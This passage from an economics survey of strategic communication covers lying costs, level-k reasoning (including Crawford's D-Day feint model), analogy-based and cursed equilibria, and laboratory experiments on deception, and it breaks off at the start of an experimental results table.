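A penalty could instead fall on deception. Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, let the sender's cost depend on how far her message moves the receiver's belief from the one he should hold under her equilibrium strategy. An exaggeration that everyone expects and corrects for therefore carries no penalty. In their opening example, the receiver thinks a proposal is good with probability one third and accepts only if that probability reaches one half, and the sender always wants him to accept. With no cost of deception, he ignores her and refuses. If the cost equals the distance she shifts his belief, passing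 off a bad proposal as good gains her 1 and costs her 1, so an equilibrium exists in which she tells the truth. In the standard game with squared losses, they show that raising this cost has a similar effect to reducing the sender's bias. Their receivers are all strategic, however, so the model doesn't show how such a penalty would affect naive ones.

### Educating receivers or reducing the bias

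The previous section showed, on an unlimited scale, why Ottaviani and Squintani prefer reducing bias to warning the audience. A scale with a top gives a second reason, because warnings shrink the range of states that the sender reveals, while a smaller bias widens it. The table compares the two policies for the hotel reviewer, with losses averaged over all hotels.

| | Before (α = 0.5, b = 0.5) | Education (α = 0.25) | Smaller bias (b = 0.25) |
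|---|---|---|---|
| Quality revealed exactly | 0 to 8.8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 9.4 |
| Inflation in that range | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Loss of a naive reader | 0.94 | 3.47 | 0.24 |
| Loss of a strategic reader | 0.014 | 0.067 | 0.002 |
| Loss averaged over all readers | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Reviewer's loss | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.06 |

As on the unlimited scale, education helps the readers it reaches and hurts the reviewer and those who remain naive. When the scale has a top, education also slightly hurts readers who were strategic all along, because more hotels get a 10.

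Halving the bias makes every reader better off. The reviewer's loss also falls, but it measures only how far readers' actions are from the one she wants, so it leaves out any commissions she gives up to become less biased.

Education does the smaller part of its damage by shrinking the revealed range. The smaller range accounts for the rise from 0.014 to 0.067 among strategic receivers, which would be hard to notice in practice. Ottaviani and Squintani point out that if naive receivers accepted numbers above the top of the scale, the sender could reveal every state even though the states are bounded. Education would then not shrink the range, though the sender would still exaggerate more to the remaining naive receivers.

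The rise in the average loss again depends on squaring the errors. If the loss is the size of the error, the average over all readers rises only from about 0.49 to 0.53.

Lying costs can reverse the result. Suppose that the scale has no top and that the sender faces both a naive share α and a penalty k(m − x)². The two restraints add up, and the same first-order condition gives inflation of b/(α + k). A naive receiver's loss is b²/(α + k)², so the loss averaged over all receivers is

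αb²/(α + k)²

This expression falls as α falls whenever α is smaller than k. For example, with b = 0.5 and k = 1, cutting the naive share from one half to one quarter lowers the average loss from 0.056 to 0.040. The remaining naive receivers do slightly worse, but the penalty limits how much the sender exaggerates. Education is therefore most likely to backfire where lying carries almost no penalty and the naive share is the main restraint on exaggeration. It can reduce total harm where regulators or the sender's own conscience already limit her exaggeration.

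The effect of making a few more people strategic also depends on the equilibrium. It changes nothing in the interval equilibria that can survive when few receivers are naive, such as the one with the reports "x is 0.15" and "x is 0.65".

Regulators can also restrict the form of messages. Marvin Deversi and his co-authors study senders who are allowed to be vague. Theory predicts that a sender who may face a naive receiver will disclose a range that separates her from worse senders but leaves the upper end open, much as a shop advertises "up to 50% off". Senders in their experiment did this and systematically misled some receivers. When the rules required precise statements, senders disclosed less often, but their disclosures were easier to interpret. Both the theory and the data suggest that requiring precision improves communication overall and helps naive receivers most, and like a smaller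 bias, it protects them without requiring them to become strategic.

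## Lying to receivers who reason only a few steps ahead

An investor can distrust a share tip without working out the analyst's whole strategy. He may reason that analysts exaggerate, discount the figure and stop there. In the work of Kartik and his co-authors, partly naive receivers discount by a fixed rule, whatever the sender's bias. Level-k theory instead derives the discount from how the receiver reasons about the sender. A player starts from a simple picture of how the other side behaves and works out the best reply to it. He may then work out the other side's best reply to that, and then his own best reply, but he stops after a few steps.

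### One step at a time

A guessing game shows what it means to reason only a few steps ahead. Each player picks a number between 0 and 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks 0. A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, survey how people respond to games that are new to them, and argue that models of this kind of limited reasoning often predict behaviour better than equilibrium does. When newspapers recruited more than 7,500 volunteers for guessing games, the guesses peaked near 33 and 22.

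The starting picture, called level 0, need not describe any real player. Crawford and colleagues explain that it is what a level-1 player imagines about others, and what a level-2 player imagines that level-1 players imagine. Estimates usually put few or no people at level 0 and most at levels 1 and 2. The survey suggests that people stop reasoning early mainly because they expect others to, though the evidence is inconclusive.

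Crawford argues that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first try to understand its literal meaning and only then consider the speaker's motives. Level-k models of communication therefore start with a level-0 sender who tells the truth, m = x, and a level-0 receiver who believes her, rather than with players who choose at random, which fits communication poorly.

The higher levels follow from this. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe her, so she says x + b, which would lead him to take exactly the action she wants. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts b. A level-2 sender expects him to subtract b, so she says x + 2b, and a level-2 receiver subtracts 2b. In general, a level-k sender says x + kb and a level-k receiver subtracts kb. When a level-j sender meets a level-k receiver, he acts on

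x + jb − kb = x + (j − k)b

so she misleads him by (j − k)b.

Suppose a share is worth $20 and the analyst's bias is $1. A level-2 analyst publishes $22. A level-1 investor acts on $21, as she hoped. A credulous investor acts on $22, a level-2 investor on $20 and a level-3 investor on $19. The level-3 investor corrects too much, and his error is as large as the level-1 investor's.

Averaged over many such meetings, the receivers' error is b times the gap between the senders' average level and the receivers'. Senders therefore fool receivers as a group only if they reason further on average. If both groups have the same mix of levels, the errors cancel, though many individual receivers are still wrong. (Authors number the levels differently, and this matters here. In the numbering that Crawford and colleagues use in their survey, a level-1 receiver believes what he hears, since that is the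 best reply to a truthful sender. The same mix of levels on both sides can then leave receivers too optimistic on average.)

These rules do not form an equilibrium. If every receiver subtracts s from the message, the sender's best message is x + s + b, which leaves receivers' estimates b above the true state. If receivers learn to subtract s + b, she does better to add another b. On a scale with no top, no constant amount of inflation leaves both sides without a reason to change. A level-1 sender stops at x + b only because she is wrong about her receivers, and she could correct that mistake by seeing how they respond. Level-k reasoning is therefore mainly a theory of how people behave in unfamiliar situations, and by itself it gives no reason to expect lies to keep deceiving receivers.

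Inflation stays bounded when a fixed share α of receivers always take the message literally. A sender with bias b who expects the other receivers to subtract s does best to inflate by b + (1 − α)s. With b = 1 and α = 0.5, she inflates by 1 if she expects no discount, by 1.5 if she expects strategic receivers to subtract 1, and by 1.75 if she expects them to subtract 1.5. Each further step adds half as much as the one before, so inflation approaches 2, which is b/α. Kartik and his co-authors found the same inflation in equilibrium.

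### Lying about a plan

Senders also lie about what they are going to do. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) uses D-Day to frame a simple game. Before the Allies invaded France in June 1944, they placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land near Calais. The Germans concentrated their defences there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford acknowledges that the real history was much more complex.

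The Allies are the sender. They send a message, "Calais" or "Normandy", which costs them nothing, and then choose where to attack. The Germans hear the message and choose which place to defend, without seeing the Allies' choice. An attack on a defended place gains the Allies nothing. An attack on an undefended Normandy is worth 1 to them, and an attack on an undefended Calais is worth v, which is more than 1 because Calais was the easier target. Whatever the Allies gain, the Germans lose. With v = 1.4, the Allies' payoffs are:

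| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

In the standard theory, messages can make no difference in this game. If the Germans could learn anything from the message, they would use it against the Allies, so the Allies would do better to send an uninformative one. Both sides must therefore randomize. The Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + v), or 0.42, and the Germans defend Calais with probability v/(1 + v), or 0.58. The Allies gain 0.58 on average whichever place they attack.

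This does not explain why the Germans responded to a message that their enemy could easily fake. Nor does it explain why the Allies, if they expected to fool the Germans, did not pretend to attack Normandy and land at Calais, the more valuable target. Crawford discusses an earlier equilibrium model of the operation by Hendricks and McAfee. In it, the attacker misleads by actually dividing its forces between two places, and the defender sees only a noisy signal of the division. Some misrepresentation must occur in that model, and it sometimes succeeds. But the two places are interchangeable, so the model does not explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy instead of the reverse.

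Crawford's solution lets each side be one of several types. A level-1 sender expects the German receiver to believe her, so she says "Normandy" and attacks Calais. A level-1 receiver expects this lie and inverts the message, defending whichever place she did not name. A level-2 sender expects him to invert it, so she says "Calais" and attacks Calais, telling the truth to mislead him. A level-2 receiver expects the truth and believes the message. Since there are only two places to name, each further step of reasoning reverses the message or the response instead of increasing an exaggeration.

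Level-k senders are therefore all either liars or truth-tellers, and level-k receivers are all either believers or inverters. A believer may be credulous or may have reasoned through a double bluff, and either could explain the Germans' mistake. Liars and truth-tellers both attack Calais, the larger prize, because each expects to fool the receiver.

The remaining players are strategic. Crawford calls them Sophisticated and the others Mortal. Sophisticated players know v and the share of each type on both sides, and they choose their best strategy given this information and the possibility that their opponent is also strategic. Mortal players' behaviour is fixed, as it was for naive receivers, and their presence again means that messages are no longer cheap talk.

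### Why the Allies would feint at Calais

Suppose that a German commander is a believer with probability 0.5, an inverter with probability 0.2 and strategic with probability 0.3. An Allied commander is a truth-teller with probability 0.5, a liar with probability 0.2 and strategic with probability 0.3. In equilibrium, strategic Germans defend Calais whatever they hear. A strategic Allied commander then has four options:

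| Says | Attacks | Germans who leave the target undefended | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | Normandy | Believers and strategic receivers (0.8) | 0.8 |
| "Normandy" | Calais | Believers (0.5) | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 |
| "Normandy" | Normandy | Inverters and strategic receivers (0.5) | 0.5 |
| "Calais" | Calais | Inverters (0.2) | 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 |

Her best choice is to feint at Calais and attack Normandy. A successful attack on Calais is worth more, but an attack on Normandy succeeds more often because both the believers and the strategic Germans defend Calais.

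The strategic Germans know that she will do this, but they still defend Calais when they hear "Calais" because they cannot tell which kind of sender is speaking. The message comes from a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, with probability 0.5, and from a strategic sender, who will attack Normandy, with probability 0.3. The chance of an attack on Calais is then 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The Germans' expected loss is 0.625 × 1.4 = 0.875 if they defend Normandy and only 0.375 if they defend Calais. If they hear "Normandy", the sender must be a liar, who will attack Calais, so they defend Calais and lose nothing.

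The strategic Germans thus lose without being misled. They know there is a 37.5% chance that the message is a feint, and they accept that risk to stop the more numerous truth-tellers at the more dangerous place. A believer who hears "Calais" makes the same choice, but he wrongly thinks he knows where the attack will come.

The strategic Germans still do much better than the others. Averaged over all senders, they lose 0.3, believers lose 0.58 and inverters lose 0.7. Inverters do worst in this example because truth-tellers are the most common senders, so receivers who reverse every message usually defend the wrong place. On the Allied side, strategic senders gain 0.8, liars 0.7 and truth-tellers only 0.28.

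Nobody in this equilibrium has to randomise. Crawford points out that strategic players can find their strategies by eliminating choices that could not be best, in at most three steps. They need to know how common the different types are, which people could learn from many roughly similar conflicts. In the standard equilibrium, each side must instead get a delicate balance of probabilities right in a battle that happens only once.

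### When she attacks Calais instead

The result holds only if there are enough strategic receivers. Suppose the shares on the German side are 0.6 believers, 0.2 inverters and 0.2 strategic receivers. A feint at Calais followed by an attack on Normandy still yields 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais now yields 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, so the strategic sender switches. The strategic Germans still defend Calais and now lose nothing, because every sender attacks there.

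In general, if believers outnumber inverters, the sender compares v times the share of believers with the combined share of believers and strategic receivers. She prefers the feint at Calais when

v × (share of believers) + (share of inverters) < 1

The left side is 0.9 in the original example and 1.04 with more believers. A larger prize has the same effect. If v were 1.8, she would attack Calais even with the original German population, since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9.

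The feint at Calais also works only if strategic senders number less than v times the truth-tellers. Otherwise, strategic Germans would respond to "Calais" by defending Normandy. In the example, the limit is 0.7 and the share of strategic senders is 0.3. Crawford also considers a population in which liars are three times as common as truth-tellers and believers three times as common as inverters. At v = 1.4, the feint then requires that believers make up less than 58% of receivers and strategic senders less than 26% of senders. He considers these ranges plausible, but nobody knows the shares for 1944. The model shows how the deception could have made sense to both sides, but it is not evidence that the commanders reasoned this way.

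Crawford later makes a stronger claim. He says in his 2019 lecture and in his survey with Costa-Gomes and Iriberri that strategic senders never attack the more valuable target in a sensible equilibrium of this kind. This contradicts his earlier conditions, which allow equilibria where the sender feints at Normandy and attacks Calais. He calls these equilibria "reverse Fortitude" after the operation's codename. The example with 0.6 believers is one of them.

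The same reasoning explains why Kongming lit campfires on Huarong Road, where his troops really were. If inverters outnumber believers, the sender does better by telling the truth about where she will attack. For example, with 0.2 believers, 0.5 inverters and 0.3 strategic receivers, saying "Normandy" and attacking Normandy gives her a payoff of 0.8, because the inverters defend Calais. Cao Cao was an inverter, and the sender again won at the less valuable of the two places, since both generals would otherwise have preferred the main road.

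Receivers can also take a message about a fact to mean its opposite. Four days before the 2004 American presidential election, Osama bin Laden released a broadcast attacking George W. Bush. Crawford and colleagues quote the journalist Ron Suskind's report that CIA analysts concluded bin Laden wanted to help Bush win. A voter who opposed bin Laden and took the attack at face value would vote for Bush, while one who reasoned like the analysts would vote for Bush's opponent, John Kerry.

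### How strategic players protect the others

Teaching people to discount a share tip can hurt those who still believe it, because the analyst then exaggerates more. In the D-Day game, having more strategic players can instead help those who believe the message. When strategic players are common on both sides, believers lose no more than anyone else.

Suppose 0.7 of senders are strategic, 0.2 are truth-tellers and 0.1 are liars. The table compares two German populations that face them, again with v = 1.4.

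| | Few strategic receivers | Many strategic receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Believers, inverters, strategic receivers | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Loss of a believer | 1.12 | 0.58 |
| Loss of an inverter | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Loss of a strategic receiver | 0 | 0.58 |
| Average loss | 0.73 | 0.58 |

When few receivers are strategic, a strategic sender always says "Normandy" and attacks Calais. A believer then defends the wrong place against every strategic sender and every liar, so he loses 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12.

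If half the Germans are strategic, she can't keep doing this, because they would all defend Calais along with the inverters. Her attack would succeed only against the remaining believers, for a payoff of 0.42. In equilibrium the strategic Germans randomise to offset the others' predictable responses. After hearing "Normandy", the believers defend Normandy, so the strategic Germans defend it only 23% of the time. After hearing "Calais", the inverters defend Normandy, and the strategic Germans do so 43% of the time. Either way, the chance that a randomly drawn German defends Normandy is 0.42, as in the game without messages. Neither message gives the sender an advantage, so she expects 0.58 wherever she attacks.

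Strategic senders do the same for receivers. Truth-tellers and liars always attack Calais, so a strategic receiver could exploit them if they were the only senders. In one such equilibrium, a strategic sender says "Calais" two-thirds of the time and attacks Calais only one-sixth of the time, whatever she has said. The chance of an attack on Calais is therefore 0.3 + 0.7/6, or 0.42, after either message. Every receiver loses 0.58 on average whatever he does with the message, so believers do no worse than other receivers.

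A strategic investor who works out the true value of a share does not stop the analyst from exaggerating to everyone else, but a strategic German who works out the plan defeats the attack. A sender who always exploits believers in the same way becomes predictable to the strategic Germans, and if there are enough of them, the exploitation no longer benefits the sender.

Full protection requires many strategic players on both sides. Truth-tellers and liars together can make up at most 1/(1 + v) of senders, or 42%, because they all attack Calais and strategic senders can offset them only by attacking Normandy. Neither believers nor inverters can exceed 42% of receivers. If only one side has many strategic players, protection is incomplete or absent. The left column of the table, where 70% of senders are strategic and most receivers are believers, is the worst case for believers.

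Believers do not always gain when strategic players become more common. In the first D-Day example, which had fewer strategic players on both sides, believers also lost 0.58, because truth-tellers were common and strategic senders attacked the less valuable place. Strategic players earn more than the others when they are rare and the same when they are common, so Crawford expects the types to coexist in the long run.

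### Who chose the starting point?

Every step of this reasoning depends on a truthful sender or a credulous receiver at level 0, and nobody observes level 0 directly. If the level-0 sender picked messages at random, a level-1 receiver would ignore them. A level-2 sender would then have no reason to prefer one message to another, so the theory could not predict which way she would lie.

The main objection to level-k models is that modellers choose the starting point, level 0, to suit each game. They use random choice for guessing games, literal meaning for messages, and whatever stands out for games of choosing among labelled options. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, accept that this may be a useful first step, but argue that a theory with explanatory power needs level-0 assumptions that apply across a reasonably wide range of games. Otherwise,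 a good fit shows only that behaviour in each game, taken separately, is consistent with some plausible starting point.

They tested this with games in which two players each chose one of the same four or eight boxes. In one version the boxes contained the words "love", "hate", "detest" and "dislike", so that one stood out. Depending on the game, both players wanted to match, both wanted to differ, or one wanted to match and the other to differ, as in hide-and-seek. A naive person who responds only to the labels should behave the same way in all of these games, whatever catches his eye.

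Hargreaves Heap and colleagues derived two predictions from this assumption that do not depend on how many players are at each level. The odd box should attract at least a third of choices, averaged over hiders, seekers and players trying to differ. Its popularity in each role should also be the same whether there are four boxes or eight. The results from 280 participants gave little support to the theory. They also showed that a plausible level-k model can often be made to fit hide-and-seek data even when the theory is wrong.

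Crawford and colleagues reply to such objections by arguing that level 0 should capture people's intuitions before they think strategically, and that these intuitions do carry over between games. As evidence, they cite Crawford and Iriberri, who estimated how common each level was in one set of hide-and-seek games and used the same estimates to explain play in a card game. This is a weaker test than Hargreaves Heap and colleagues', because Crawford and Iriberri still had to decide which cards stood out and fit a parameter for which stood out more.

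The other reply is specific to communication and is more persuasive. They argue that it would be odd if someone's first reading of a message did not favour its literal meaning, even when he ends up rejecting it. A word such as "Calais" has a meaning before the game begins, while nothing outside the game determines which box will stand out. Models of several problems, including conflicts over plans, coordination and reports about private information, have used the same starting point. The games that Hargreaves Heap and colleagues studied involved no messages, so their results do not directly test this starting point.

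Modellers also disagree somewhat about level 0. Ellingsen and Östling, who study players trying to coordinate, assume that level-0 receivers act at random and that senders slightly prefer honesty, so a sender who does not care which message she sends tells the truth. In the share-tip example, a sender who expects her message to be ignored then reports x, a receiver who expects this believes her, and a sender who expects to be believed says x + b. The exaggeration begins a step later, but the prediction that senders lie toward the action they want still holds, as long as a sender with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth.

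## Receivers whose beliefs are right on average but too coarse

A level-1 investor misjudges analysts because he stops reasoning too soon, and watching their forecasts for a few seasons could teach him how much to discount them. Other receivers have already learned from experience how senders behave on average, but they still go wrong because they apply that average to situations in which senders behave quite differently.

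### One average for several situations

Jehiel (2005), in *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, introduced a model of people whose beliefs are right on average but too coarse. He doubts that people who face many situations collect enough evidence to learn what others do in each one, as standard theory assumes they do, and thinks they rely on summary statistics instead.

In a later survey, *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (2026), he gives a general definition. Each player groups the situations in which others act into analogy classes, and knows only how often others take each action across a whole class. In equilibrium, each player does the best they can on the assumption that others behave in the average way throughout a class, and these averages match what everyone actually does. Common situations count for more in the average than rare ones, so a player expects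 people in rare situations to behave much as they do in common ones. If every class contains only one situation, the result is an ordinary equilibrium.

Suppose that a share p = 0.2 of financial advisers earn commissions and want clients to choose an action 4 above the true state (b = 4). The other advisers always report truthfully. Clients can see who earns commissions, but they know only the average amount d by which advice exceeds the truth across all advisers. They therefore subtract d from every adviser's report.

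A conflicted adviser who expects the discount says x + b + d, so that her client acts on x + b. Truthful advisers add nothing. The average inflation is therefore p(b + d), and clients' statistics are correct only if this equals d:

d = p(b + d), and therefore d = pb/(1 − p)

Here d is 1, and a conflicted adviser inflates by b + d = b/(1 − p) = 5. Clients act 4 too high after conflicted advice and 1 too low after honest advice, so their average error is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.

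The discount makes clients worse off as a group. Conflicted advisers add more to offset it and still get the action they want, while clients of honest advisers now make an error they would have avoided by taking the advice at face value. If all clients believed every word, conflicted advisers would add 4 and the average squared loss would be 0.2 × 16 = 3.2. With the discount, the average loss is 3.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. Yet no client can gain by abandoning the discount alone, because conflicted advisers already add 5 and that client's loss would rise to 0.2 × 25 = 5.

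The truthful advisers keep the inflation from growing without limit. If they too were strategic and wanted clients to act on the true state, they would add d to their reports to cancel the discount. Average inflation would then exceed any discount clients chose, and there would be no equilibrium of this kind.

Clients make a mistake here only because they can see which advisers are conflicted and ignore it. Suppose instead that the commissions were hidden and that all states over a wide range were equally likely. A fully strategic client would then also subtract 1, because any report would have an 80% chance of being true and a 20% chance of being 5 too high. So a researcher who finds that clients discount all advice equally needs to know what they could see before concluding that they reason badly.

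### Receivers who overlook what others know

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, studied a related mistake. Their players correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. A parameter χ measures the mistake as the probability a player assigns to others choosing actions at their average frequencies regardless of what they know. At χ = 0 the players are fully rational, and at χ = 1 they see no connection between what others do and what others know.

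Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car offered at $1,000. Half the cars are lemons, worth nothing to anyone. The others are worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which kind she has, and at this price she agrees to sell only lemons. A rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer knows that sellers agree half the time, but does not connect this with the quality of the car. He values it at the average of $1,500 and buys a lemon. A partly cursed buyer, with degree of cursedness χ, values it at $1,500 × χ, so he buys if χ exceeds two thirds.

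Jehiel shows that full cursedness is a special case of his own concept, in which a player groups together all the situations that look the same to him given his private information. He is less satisfied with partial cursedness, because someone who believes in a blend of the average behaviour and the true behaviour would seem to need to know the true behaviour, and would then have no use for the average. Ran Spiegler has suggested that people may see two sets of statistics, one coarse and one fine, and combine them, but Jehiel finds it unclear why both would be available. In defence of the single parameter, Eyster and Rabin report that, with one exception, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the experiments they analysed better than full rationality.

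A cursed receiver responds too little to messages, unlike a naive receiver, who responds too much. After any message, his belief is a weighted average of the correct inference, with weight 1 − χ, and his prior belief, with weight χ. If a message should move his estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, a receiver with χ = 0.5 moves only to 0.575. A fully cursed receiver (χ = 1) keeps his prior belief after every message, so messages cannot mislead him.

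Silence can mislead him, though. Eyster and Rabin consider election candidates who can reveal or conceal damaging facts but cannot lie about them. Rational voters assume the worst of a silent candidate, so every candidate reveals what she knows. Cursed voters think that good candidates may be silent too. Suppose that a candidate's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that all candidates below some level s keep quiet. Voters then put a silent candidate's quality at (1 − χ)s/2 + χ/2. The candidate at s is indifferent when this equals s, which gives

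s = χ/(1 + χ)

With χ = 0.5, the worst third of candidates stay silent. Voters estimate these candidates' average quality at 1/3, but it is actually 1/6. Eyster and Rabin say that experimental data from Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey support the prediction that people may conceal information even when it is not especially bad.

### Earning trust cheaply

Cursed equilibrium covers games in which players do not revise their beliefs as play goes on. Many deceptions depend on such revision, because the deceiver first earns the victim's trust. David Ettinger and Jehiel modelled this in a 2005 working paper, *Towards a Theory of Deception*, published as *A Theory of Deception* (2010). They define deception as inducing mistaken inferences through one's actions and then exploiting them. The mistake they have in mind is the fundamental attribution error from psychology, the tendency to explain behaviour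 by a person's character and underweight the situation.

The receiver knows that there are different types of sender and how each type behaves on average, but not how each type's behaviour varies with the situation. He otherwise updates his beliefs correctly, using Bayes' rule.

The working paper uses the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. Some senders are manipulative and find eye contact a slight effort, while the others slightly enjoy it. In casual meetings, the receiver has no decision to make, so only non-manipulative senders look him in the eye. In strategic meetings, he can do the sender a favour, but does so only if he is confident enough that she isn't manipulative. Both know which kind of meeting they are in.

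Suppose that half of all people are manipulative, that one meeting in five is strategic, and that the receiver needs to be at least 70% sure. The deception then works as follows:

1. Manipulative senders make eye contact in every strategic meeting and in no casual one, which is 20% of their meetings. Other senders always make it.
2. The receiver knows these two overall rates but does not separate strategic meetings from casual ones.
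3. When a sender looks him in the eye, he puts the chance that she is not manipulative at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%, and does her the favour.
4. The favour is worth more to a manipulative sender than the slight effort, so she keeps making eye contact in strategic meetings, and the rates in the first step stay correct.

But in strategic meetings everyone makes eye contact, so the receiver learns nothing from it. The true chance is 50%, and he ought to refuse. A rational receiver would not make this mistake, so manipulative senders would make eye contact in only 43% of strategic meetings with him. On seeing it, he would be exactly 70% sure and would grant the favour just often enough to offset their effort, leaving them no net gain.

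The deception works fully only if strategic meetings make up no more than 43% of all meetings. Above that, manipulative senders would make eye contact too often overall for it to reassure the receiver.

Unlike the errors of the adviser's clients, this receiver's errors do not cancel out. His beliefs are correct on average across all meetings, but he makes decisions only in strategic ones, where he is always too trusting. The sender also deceives him without lying, because eye contact is not an assertion.

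The published paper applies the theory to bargaining. A house seller admits to small problems with the heating, which makes the buyer more likely to think she is honest and to believe her next claim, that another buyer is waiting. Suppose that half of sellers always tell the truth, and the rest tell the truth about the heating but lie about the other buyer. The buyer knows that dishonest sellers lie half the time, but not which of their claims are lies. Before the admission, he thinks any claim she makes has a 75% chance of being true. Afterwards, he thinks she is honest with probability two thirds, and his confidence in her next claim rises to 83%. The correct probability for that claim is 50%, with or without the admission.

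In an example from Jehiel, an employer watches a new worker during a probation period, then either leaves him unsupervised or imposes controls, which cost her something but guarantee that he works. Impatient workers shirk during probation, end up under control and work from then on. Because employment lasts much longer than probation, their overall record is excellent. Patient workers are left unsupervised and then shirk, so their record is poor. The employer knows both records, but not that the good one is due to the controls, so she concludes that impatient workers can be trusted to work unsupervised. Patient workers exploit this by working for about half of the probation period, which is enough to make her think that they may well be impatient.

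When some employers are rational and impose controls on everyone, patient workers must work more during probation to fool the others, because their overall record has improved. Rational employers can thus help the ones who are fooled. But if nearly all employers are rational, patient workers stop manipulating anyone. Everyone's record then looks excellent, and the few coarse employers wrongly leave all their workers unsupervised.

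Ettinger and Jehiel's *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021) tested their theory in the laboratory. According to a 2016 draft of the paper, the game had 20 periods, one of which counted for more than the rest. In each period, the sender reported the state, and the receiver acted on his belief about it and then learned whether she had lied. Some senders were computers that always told the truth, and the rest were people who wanted the receiver to be wrong.

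About a quarter of the time, the human senders told the truth until the important period and then lied, and this earned more than the other strategies they tried. Most receivers who had not yet caught a sender lying were not cautious in the important period. Coarse beliefs would explain their lack of caution. Suppose that one sender in five is a computer that always tells the truth, and that human senders lie half the time overall. After five true reports, a receiver who expects human senders to lie half the time in every period is 89% sure that he faces a computer. If all the human senders are waiting for the important period to lie, the correct probability is still 20%. Ettinger and Jehiel found that a model in which three quarters of subjects reason coarsely could account for their data, while the standard equilibrium could not.

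### Why these mistakes are hard to unlearn

A naive investor who trusts a biased analyst always errs in the same direction, so he will eventually see the pattern if he keeps any record of his errors. The clients in the adviser example, however, can check their records for years and find that their discount is right on average. To discover the mistake, they would have to keep separate records for conflicted and honest advisers, and the overall average gives them no reason to.

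Jehiel models this with a stream of new players, each given statistics about how earlier players behaved in each class. They respond to these statistics as well as they can, and their own behaviour adds to the data for the next arrivals. He shows that his equilibria are exactly the points at which this process settles. At such a point, new data keep confirming the players' beliefs, so more data of the same kind would not improve them. He leaves open under what conditions the process settles.

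The argument depends on how people learn. If a client stays with one conflicted adviser and finds out the true state each time, the client's estimate is always 4 too high, and the client can learn from this as easily as a naive investor can. The mistake lasts longer when people change advisers often or rely on published averages rather than their own experience. In Jehiel's account, each person plays only once.

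The remedy depends on why people lump cases together, and Jehiel offers three possible reasons. They may receive only pooled statistics, in which case publishing separate figures for conflicted advisers would solve the problem. They may instead fail to notice some features of a situation, or simplify on purpose because there is too much to learn, and in either case they might not read separate figures. An experiment published in 2011 by Jehiel, Steffen Huck and others gives some support to the first and third reasons. Subjects played two different games and saw how others had played, with the data either pooled across the games or shown separately for each. Their behaviour largely fit Jehiel's theory. When they received raw data that were hard to process, some of them seemed to fall back on simple pooled averages.

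Jehiel's theory faces much the same objection as level-k models, because the modeller can choose the analogy classes to fit the behaviour. Jehiel replies that when the classes come from the statistics people receive, they are part of the environment, just as who knows what is. He admits that there is little work on whether results hold under different classes. The objection is stronger when the classes come from attention or simplification, because nobody observes them directly.

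### When coarse understanding helps

Grouping states together can also make communication possible. In the standard game with a state between 0 and 1, the sender's messages convey nothing once the bias reaches 1/4. Jehiel and Koessler (2008), in *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations*, found that a receiver who groups states into classes may learn more from a biased sender than a rational receiver would.

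Suppose b = 0.3 and the receiver knows only how often senders use each message in the lower half of the states and in the upper half. The sender says "low" when the state is below 0.087 and "high" otherwise. The receiver knows that "low" comes only from the lower half, so he acts on the middle of that half, 0.25, although the true average is about 0.04. After "high" he acts on 0.52. A sender at 0.087 wants an action of 0.387, halfway between the two, so she is indifferent and the strategy is an equilibrium. A rational receiver would respond to "low" with an action so far below what she wants that she would never say it. The coarse receiver's higher action makes the message worth sending. Both players do better than with a rational receiver, as the receiver's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.068 and the sender's from 0.173 to 0.158.

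*Cheap Talk with Coarse Understanding* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2020) also uses a cheap talk model, but Jehiel classes it as a model of coarse language on the sender's side. Under his definition, a sender who groups several messages together expects receivers to respond to each as they respond to the group on average, so she may choose a message that serves her badly. Here the sender holds the false belief, whereas Ettinger and Jehiel's senders understand the game and exploit receivers who do not.

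In the model of Kfir Eliaz and his co-authors, the receiver groups cases coarsely and the sender chooses the grouping. The conflicted advisers in the earlier example would keep the statistics pooled, because clients who saw separate figures would subtract 5 from these advisers' reports instead of 1.

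## What experiments and stock-market data show about receivers

Laboratory experiments can show whether receivers are naive, because the experimenter draws the state, sets the bias and records the message and the receiver's action. Students typically play the sender-receiver game at computers for money, with a different partner each round.

### When receivers would do better to ignore the sender

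Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran such an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely. The sender saw it and sent a message of the form "The number I received is 7", and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points for matching the state and fewer points the further his action was from it. The sender's ideal action was higher than the state by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, which both players knew. No two students played each other more than once, and after each round both players saw the state, the message and the action.

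The table gives the correlations between states, messages and actions, where 1 means two quantities move together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The predictions come from the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | State and message: predicted, found | Message and action: predicted, found | State and action: predicted, found |
|---|---|---|---|
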